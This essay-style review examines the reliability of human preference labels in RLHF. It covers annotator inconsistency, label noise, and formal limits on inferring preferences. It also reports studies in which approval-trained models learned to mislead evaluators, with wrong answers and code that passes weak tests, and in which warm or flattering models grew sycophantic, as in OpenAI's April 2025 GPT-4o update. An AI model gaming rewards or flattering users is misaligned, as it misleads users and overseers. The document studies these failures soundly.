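Wu tested annotators with a version of the photograph-swapping experiment. Each of the 50 participants picked the better answer in 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, participants saw their chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked to explain why they had picked it. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

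The 50 participants failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them reported none. One participant had picked an answer explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because of the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

As with the photographs, failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. Wu used language models to classify the written reasons, and then checked the results:

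| What the participant wrote | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

Among people who did not report the swap but gave specific reasons, more described the answer they had chosen than the one on the screen. Those who described their original choice evidently remembered something about it and may have had good grounds for it. Others may have noticed the swap and not bothered to object. Nine participants who reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

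The 56 per cent agreement with the original labels is more worrying than the missed swaps. However, it measures agreement with other people, and Wu did not repeat any pairs without a swap. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people who had received a swapped face tended to choose it later, which suggests that, at least for faces, some of their original preferences were weak enough to change.

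The swaps cast doubt on written reasons as a check on quality, because Wu's participants could often defend choices they had not made. Lv and colleagues used such reasons for auditing, and required their experts to explain each choice in one to three sentences. The swaps would not damage a real dataset, because a developer records the click before asking for reasons. Replacing annotators with language models would not easily solve the problem, since most of the models Wu tested usually abandoned their verdict when a user disagreed.

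### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the HH-RLHF labels at random, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on 8,552 pairs that kept their original labels. For the smaller of two types of model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of the training labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30 per cent were. The reward signal, meaning the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were reversed, and for the larger one, when about 33 per cent were.

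The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. Take answers A and B from the example of the patient with a cough, whose scores were one point apart, so that annotators picked A 73 per cent of the time. If a fraction s of the labels is reversed at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

0.73(1 - s) + 0.27s

and the formula turns that share back into a score gap:

| Labels reversed | Share favouring A | Score gap | Labels needed for the same confidence that A is ahead |
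|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | 100 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 | 172 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 326 |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 | 768 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Answer A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it falls slowly, while the gap between the scores starts shrinking immediately. A smaller gap is not necessarily harmful, because a developer who uses the scores to pick the best of several answers needs only their order.

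With a limited number of labels, however, the order does change. When 10 per cent of the labels were corrupted, Wu's smaller model ranked 11 per cent of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. When 30 per cent were corrupted, it ranked 20 per cent differently. Many of these changes don't show up in the accuracy figure, because some of them correct errors. Two models trained on the same labels from different random starting points would also differ a little.

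Wu then had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels graded the picks. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and at 50 per cent there was no improvement. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks still rose as they had more answers to choose from, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four, even if the numbers are meaningless. A developer who watched only those scores would think the answers were steadily improving. Because the grader was also trained on HH-RLHF, the test measures how far the picks departed from the original labels rather than how good they were.

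Errors did far more damage when Wu concentrated them in close pairs. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu considers this worrying because annotators are least certain about close pairs. But an annotator who can't decide will guess, and a guess is wrong about half the time. Wu reversed all the close pairs, which would happen only if annotators were systematically wrong about them.

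### Ratings against rankings

Labels also depend on how developers ask for them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and rankings of the same AI answers. The ratings implied a different preference from the rankings in about 60 per cent of cases. For some pairs, people rated the denser answer higher when scoring each answer separately but chose the more accurate one when comparing the two. Models trained on rankings did better than models trained on ratings when evaluators compared answers, but not when evaluators rated them.

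The 60 per cent figure overstates the effect of the method. Some of the disagreement probably comes from ties, since two answers can both earn 5 out of 7 even if one is slightly better. The retest after three days suggests that some would occur even if the method stayed the same. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers would need to collect both ratings and rankings twice from the same people, much as Loomes and Pogrebna did with bets.

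Later work hasn't settled which method is better. Wu cites a 2025 study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which found that simple changes to wording or display shifted annotators' preferences. Lv and colleagues tested both methods with AI models as the judges. GPT-5 agreed with the experts' preference in 60.3 per cent of pairs when it scored the two reports separately and in 59.9 per cent when it compared them directly. The two methods may have been right about different pairs, so their similar accuracy doesn't show that they gave the same verdicts.

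Researchers also disagree about whether to let annotators say they can't decide. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option, for the same reason that survey researchers offer "don't know". Lv and colleagues forced a choice, because allowing ties in their pilot studies concentrated the uncertainty in borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data. They relied on the majority vote of at least three experts. Forcing a choice is reasonable if several people judge each pair, because a split vote then reveals a close call.

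### More data, better noise models and repeated questions

Collecting more labels, like averaging judgements, helps with random errors but not with errors that annotators share. In the example above, where 20 per cent of labels are reversed, a developer needs about 3.3 times as many labels to be equally sure that A is ahead, which is expensive but possible.

Another reply is that a better statistical model can deal with the errors, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is and how difficult each item is, and giving less weight to unreliable labels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these models can help but argue that one noise model can't replace their four categories, because each calls for a different response. A developer should discard or give less weight to non-attitudes, fix a confusing task, and ask more carefully about preferences that people construct as they answer.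 They add that the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms also gave lower harm ratings, which a model of symmetric errors would miss.

A sufficiently rich model could include a tendency to give low ratings, so this last point is not decisive, especially given the doubts about how inconsistency was measured. The need for suitable data is a more serious problem. If each pair has one label from one person, the data can't distinguish an unusual preference from a mistake. With several annotators per pair, the model can detect people who often disagree with the rest, but they may have different values, and averaging over people with different values creates other problems. Finding out whether annotators are consistent with themselves requires asking them the same question more than once.

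Repeating items need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8 per cent of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 project. For more important datasets, they recommend also rewording 10 to 15 per cent of items, and for the most demanding work, asking people to judge 20 to 30 per cent of the items again after one or two weeks.

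Having annotators repeat some of their choices is better for assessing a dataset than for assessing individuals. With 500 repeats, a developer can estimate the overall rate of self-agreement to within about four percentage points. But Ghafouri and colleagues consider 15 to 20 repeats per annotator enough to judge that person's consistency, which seems optimistic. Someone who repeats 80 per cent of her choices in the long run could easily repeat from 12 to 19 of 20. A developer who dismissed everyone below 70 per cent would lose some good annotators by chance.

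Repeating questions also fails to identify annotators who consistently misread them, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". To address this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the instructions, and replacing broad terms such as "high quality" with separate questions about whether an answer is accurate, complete and clear.

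## When human approval is the target: experiments and deployed systems

An annotator can be perfectly consistent and still approve of wrong answers. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to measure both approval and objective quality for the same answers. A gap between them matters more once developers train a model to win approval, because the training rewards any answer people approve of, including answers with faults they missed.

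### Confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts for ten types of error, and another group rated the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, much more than factual errors did.

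In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked some of the texts themselves and compared their error counts with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of quality.

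Hosking and his co-authors controlled the instructions, so the difference in tone is a likely cause of the missed errors, although the instructions also changed some of the content. The weakest point is the standard of comparison, because the researchers used their own error labels. They accept that these labels are not strictly unbiased, and they knew what they expected to find.

### Training a model to convince

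If people miss errors in confident answers, a model trained on their approval might become more convincing without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote code. People then judged whether the models' answers were correct, without knowing whether the models had produced them before or after RLHF. The 35 readers had three minutes for each question, and the 10 programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

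RLHF barely improved correctness on either task, but it raised approval and made people more likely to pass wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers passed before RLHF | Wrong answers passed after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general human preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
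| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the second row, readers misjudged 58.5 per cent of all answers after RLHF. They had only two options, so random guessing would have been more accurate. The programmers spent slightly longer on the code written after RLHF, so their errors were not due to a lack of effort. That code was harder to read, and even when it was wrong, it often passed every test they wrote.

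In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading experiment. The training program cut each story so short that about 87 per cent of the questions could not be answered, and the reward model did not see the story. The language model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and its reward did not depend on finding it, so it could learn little except how to argue.

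Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment in the first row with complete stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during RLHF. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, so the improvement evidently came mostly from having the whole story. Wen's team defended the missing text as realistic because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in working out who was right.

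The criticism is convincing for the reading task, but it does not undermine all the original evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not have people judge their retrained model, so nobody knows whether its remaining wrong answers had also become more convincing. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, where the program cut about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions. As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models on full correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading errors. The experiments show that training for approval can produce persuasive errors when the model lacks the information it needs to answer correctly and the reward does not measure correctness well, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

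### Training a model to be warm

The patient with the dry cough got a kind answer that was wrong and a flat one that was right. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether kinder answers are wrong more often in general. They took real conversations with AI systems, had the answers rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the result. The models, which ranged from a small version of Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o, were newer than Wen's but are no longer among the strongest.

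The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

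Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Except for the smallest, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

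In this experiment, the models became less accurate even though the rewritten answers were supposed to keep their content. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warm language in human writing often goes with not contradicting people, and that a model that learns one also learns the other. The experiment did not use approval as a reward, so it does not show that annotators would have made the models warmer, only that accuracy may fall if they do.

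### How much annotators reward agreement

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues investigated whether annotators encourage it. The researchers described the answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data by 23 features and estimated how each one affected the annotator's choice. With the other features held equal, annotators somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, and they also favoured truthful ones.

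Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is small and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets with a measure that took account of whether the user was right. Preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An annotator should prefer agreement when the user is right. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared answers with versions rewritten to be more sycophantic. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Replacing human annotators with AI judges to avoid sycophancy could therefore make it worse.

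Even a small preference can have a large effect after training. During RLHF, developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. If β is the weight of that penalty, the theoretical optimum multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model initially agrees with a mistaken user 20 per cent of the time, and annotators choose the agreeing answer in 55 per cent of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer then scores 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the odds of agreement are multiplied by

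exp(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4

The odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the trained model agrees 65 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't reach the optimum exactly, but a 5-point lean among annotators can become a much larger one in the model.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a condition under which training makes a model agree with users more, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises. Roughly, agreement increases if, among the answers the model already gives, those that agree with the user score higher on average than those that don't. If annotators notice when agreement is wrong and mark it down heavily enough, the same training reduces agreement.

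### What flattery does to the people who get it

A model's agreement is easier to check on a factual question than on whether someone behaved well. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In every post they chose, readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, 11 AI models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of these cases. In one case, reported by The Decoder, somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

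The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models and people, because the researchers chose only posts where the human verdict was against the writer. The models also affirmed 47 per cent of the statements about harmful or dishonest actions on which they took an explicit position. A typical model took one on about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly affirmed roughly a tenth of the full set.

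The experiments on users are stronger evidence. In two of them, about 800 people each imagined being the writer of a Reddit post and read an AI-written reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system instructed to do one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after affirmation than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7:

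| Answer | First imagined conflict | Second imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the relationship | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |
| The response was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also wrote letters to the other person in the imagined conflicts. Of those who had read criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read affirmation.

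Random assignment makes it very likely that the replies caused these differences. But there was no neutral reply, so the experiments can't separate the effect of affirmation from that of criticism. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as affirming. It is also unclear who was misled in the third experiment, because nobody had voted on the participants' own conflicts and, according to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants may have been right and had no reason to apologise. All the outcomes come from a single session, so it is not known whether people apologised less in the following weeks.

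People who rate an affirming reply more highly might still choose a critical AI system over a flattering one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that many of them wanted company or understanding more than advice, and the sycophantic system may have been a good choice for that purpose.

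People can also recognise strong flattery when a researcher asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots much higher for uncritical agreement than less sycophantic ones (4.36 against 2.39 in conversations about moral questions). Yet many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the affirming system "objective" or "fair". People giving a general quality rating are not asked to think about flattery, so they can enjoy it without lowering their rating.

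Newer models do not seem to be steadily more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured agreement and flattery in GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and a range of other models and found no substantial upward trend over time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon found that it praised almost anything. By 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

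OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail what went wrong. The company trains its models on several rewards at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

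No test before the release identified the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations gave good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with everyone else, people seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company weighed their impressions against the good results and released it.

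The A/B test had a proper comparison group but measured the wrong outcome. If users like flattery, a more flattering model will do well on thumbs-up/down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident. OpenAI could have checked the model against its existing Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. A former OpenAI safety researcher pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the spec ruled out sycophancy.

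The incident shows that a reward for approval can go wrong in a product with hundreds of millions of users, even when its developers know about sycophancy. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. To measure their contribution, OpenAI would have had to train the same model with and without the new reward and test both for sycophancy.

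OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and be prepared to block a release over a model's behaviour, even when A/B results were good. In an earlier statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it had blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback", a fair description of ratings that people give by pressing a button seconds after reading an answer.

### Rankings by public vote

Approval also decides how models rank on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a favourite company. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

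*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few large companies test several private versions of a model and publish the score of only one. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered private versions of their own and found that identical or nearly identical models could get noticeably different scores.

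One way to gain from such testing is luck. If ten identical versions each get a score with a random error of 10 points (one standard deviation), the best score will be about 15 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points by luck alone would require a standard deviation of about 65 points. The other way is to make versions that differ and keep the one voters like most, which is a form of training on approval even without a reward model.

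The site's operator replied that any company could test models before release, that the public score came from the released model, and that a version which wins because people prefer it has earned its rank. Collecting new votes on the chosen version removes the benefit of luck, but not of having found the style that voters like. Whether that is a problem depends on what readers take the ranking to measure.

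This became a public dispute in April 2025, when Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a very high Arena score for one of them, Maverick. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. The Arena's operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was not the released version. It published a sample of the votes and added the released version, which ranked far lower. The episode shows how much a model's style can affect its rank, but it does not show that the experimental version was less accurate, because the Arena does not measure accuracy.

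The operator had already introduced a statistical correction for style. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B + c(x_A - x_B))))

Here x measures a feature such as length or the amount of formatting, and c is how strongly voters respond to it, estimated from all the votes. If A and B are equally good, but A's answers are one unit longer and c is 0.4, A will win 60 per cent of votes. The uncorrected formula gives A a lead of 0.4, while the corrected one assigns that lead to length and gives both models the same score.

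This correction is sensible, but it can remove too much or too little. A longer answer may be better because it is more complete, in which case the correction wrongly lowers the model's score. Adjusting for length and formatting also doesn't correct for a confident tone or agreement with the user, except where these correlate with length or formatting.

### What people click on and what they say they want

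Social networks optimised for human responses long before chatbots did. They usually rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, replies and similar actions. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the posts Twitter's ranking chose for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking showed them more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose.

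This comparison isolates the effect of the ranking better than a before-and-after study could, because it uses the same people at the same time. It does not settle which measure is right, because someone who says she dislikes angry posts but always reads them may be acting on an impulse she regrets, or may be telling the researchers what sounds respectable.

Milli and colleagues also examined a ranking that used people's stated preferences instead. It showed fewer angry and hostile posts, but it may have shown more posts that agreed with what the user already thought, a milder form of the sycophancy found in chatbots.

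### Where approval and quality go together

Approval is often a good guide. When Hosking and colleagues mixed in texts that answered a different request, annotators rated these below the text beside them more than 97 per cent of the time. Wen's programmers also did reasonably well. Their verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether the code was correct, and agreed with one another only a little better, at 0.63. OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something has gone wrong.

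In these cases, people could see the fault in the answer itself or find it with a quick test. An answer to the wrong question is obvious, but a false statistic looks like a true one, and a reader with three minutes for a story of several thousand words has little chance of checking it. In training, the reward must also be calculated with access to the relevant facts, as it was when Chandna and colleagues restored the stories, so that a model can gain more from a correct answer than from one that only sounds correct.

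A moderate correlation before training does not guarantee one afterwards. Wen's team based the programming reward on the two simplest tests because this reward correlated well with the evaluators' verdicts, at 0.59. After training, the model wrote more code that passed simple tests but was wrong. The evaluators had been relying on a sign of correctness that became less informative once a model was rewarded for producing it.

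Users can also come to notice a fault over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where users had actually acted against their own values or adopted judgements that were not really theirs, perhaps because some of them had come to regret it. But it stayed above average where users had come to believe something false. Users chose whether to rate a conversation, so the ratings can't show what caused the difference. A likely reason is that a person who regrets sending a message knows something went wrong, while a person who holds a false belief thinks it is true.

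## Formal results: what can be recovered from inconsistent choices

The annotator who picked the kind but wrong answer about the cough may have wanted warmth, or she may have wanted accuracy and misjudged which answer was medically correct. Computer scientists and economists have studied whether enough choices could show which explanation is right in such cases, and what happens when a developer fits one score to many people's choices.

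### Separating wants from mistakes

Researchers who infer wants from behaviour usually represent them by a reward function R, which gives each option a number for how much the person wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, false beliefs and bad habits. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both parts. Suppose an annotator always picks A over B. At least three accounts fit:

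| What she wants | How she chooses | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0 | Takes the best option | A |
| A = -1, B = 0 | Takes the worst option | A |
| A = 0, B = 0 | Always takes A | A |

An AI system that believed the second account would give her B. Watching her make other choices would not help, because someone who takes the worst option by -R always does the same as someone who takes the best option by R. In general, let -p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

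-p(-R) = p(R)

so the two pairs match in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that some planner connects any reward function to any behaviour. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless.

The second account is absurd, but preferring the simplest account doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish R from -R. Accounts like the third are close to the simplest possible, because they only need to describe the behaviour. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a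 human being is more complex than these absurd ones, because a full description of human bias would need so many details.

The same kind of ambiguity arises in a more realistic case. An annotator who wants warmth and chooses well will pick A, and so will one who wants accuracy but takes a warm tone as a sign of it. A developer could explain the medicine and ask the annotator again, but treating her informed choice as closer to what she wants is also an assumption about how she chooses.

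We can still rule out the second account by assuming that the annotator picks the better of two options more often than not. If we also assume that she has no fixed habit of favouring one of two equally good options, we can rule out the third. Her choices can't confirm either assumption, but few people would dispute them in an easy case. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, will be sufficient to recover people's preferences. They note that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, which suggests that people share assumptions of this kind.

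### What random errors reveal

The most common assumption about human error is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βr), where r is the option's reward. For two options,

P(A over B) = exp(βr_A)/(exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B))

Here β measures how closely choices follow rewards, and is unrelated to the RLHF penalty weight that β stood for earlier. At β = 0 a person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, she picks A 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 5. Setting β = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

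Errors of this kind can reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Suppose A's lead over B is 0.5, 1 or 2, and an observer wants to know which. A perfectly rational person picks A every time in all three cases. Someone with β = 1 picks A 62, 73 or 88 per cent of the time, so the observer can identify the lead from enough choices. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some two-option problems a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which of many reward functions she has, while a noisy person's behaviour identifies it exactly.

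Systematic errors can help too, if the observer knows about them. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, each with one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned far ahead behaved much the same under all four. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, while other short-sighted drivers merged normally. Watching the most short-sighted drivers gave about as much information about their reward function as narrowing the four candidates to two, while watching the most far-sighted gave almost none.

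These were simulated people whose errors the observer understood. With real people, the observer has to estimate β as well, and choices between A and B depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. If someone picks A 73 per cent of the time, A's reward might exceed B's by 1 with β = 1, or by 0.1 with β = 10. The observer therefore can't tell from choice frequencies whether a person is careless with a strong preference or careful with a mild one.

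### What systematic errors hide

The exponential formula implies that people choose the best option most often. Suppose B, the accurate answer, is really better by 1, but A's warm tone makes A seem 2 better than it is. With β = 1, annotators pick A 73 per cent of the time, and fitting the formula to their choices gives A a lead of 1. More data only increases confidence in this mistake. An observer who used the formula, and who at first thought it equally likely that A or B was better by 1, would after 100 comparisons put the odds at about 10²⁰ to 1 in favour of A.

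*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) investigates whether estimating β separately for each kind of feedback can compensate for such biases. Separate estimates could give badly biased feedback less weight, but they can't correct the bias in the example above, because every positive β ranks the more popular answer higher.

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who treated a systematic bias as random error could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour. Knowing roughly what kind of bias a person had was often enough to do much better. A false assumption about a person's options can also mislead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who has no way to judge a cheaper product on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this concludes that she values the other product's flashy packaging. In the most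 extreme cases, the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

Researchers disagree about how accurate a model of human error needs to be. In a comparison of two answers with β = 1, a bias of 0.1 shifts the estimated lead by exactly 0.1, which matters only if the answers are nearly tied. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that small errors in the model can matter far more in more complex problems. When actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, any set of observations can be used to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. Such a case is unlikely to arise by chance, because the construction places the person's peculiarities on precisely the actions that the observer recorded.

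Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the person's behaviour departs, on average, from the assumed model, and c is a positive constant. The bound requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make her switch to vanilla. The condition fails in at least one simple navigation problem.

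Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude more pessimistically that a very slightly wrong model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Both conclusions can be true because the encouraging bound holds only under its condition. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the exponential formula tolerates many kinds of error, whereas assuming perfect rationality tolerates none. For annotators, the main worry is that the formula may not be nearly right, and a bound that shrinks with D offers little reassurance when a warm tone reverses most people's choices.

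### One score for people who disagree

Pooling choices causes problems even if every annotator chooses perfectly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model does not receive, such as who the annotator is or what instructions she had. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Suppose answer A leaves the grants out and answer B includes them, with these invented values on a scale from 0 to 1:

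| Users | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-off (60%) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Low-income (40%) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

If all users pick the answer that is better for them, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these choices scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though B is much better on average.

The averages are meaningful only if strengths of preference are comparable between people, so that a difference of 0.1 is the same benefit to every user. Suppose the low-income users' true values were 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. Their choices would be the same as before, but the averages would be 0.56 for A and 0.54 for B, making A the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

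The fitted scores follow the Borda count instead, a voting rule named after an 18th-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. To see why, suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. At the best fit, the scores satisfy

average over b of 1/(1 + exp(-(r_a - r_b))) = average over b of P(a over b)

for every answer a. The left side is the win rate that the scores predict and the right side is the one observed. Since the predicted rate rises with a's own score, answers with higher observed win rates must have higher scores.

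With two answers, the Borda winner is simply the majority's choice. With more, the two can differ. Add an answer C, a clumsier version of B. All users prefer B to C, but low-income users still prefer C to A and the others prefer A to C. The win rates are:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

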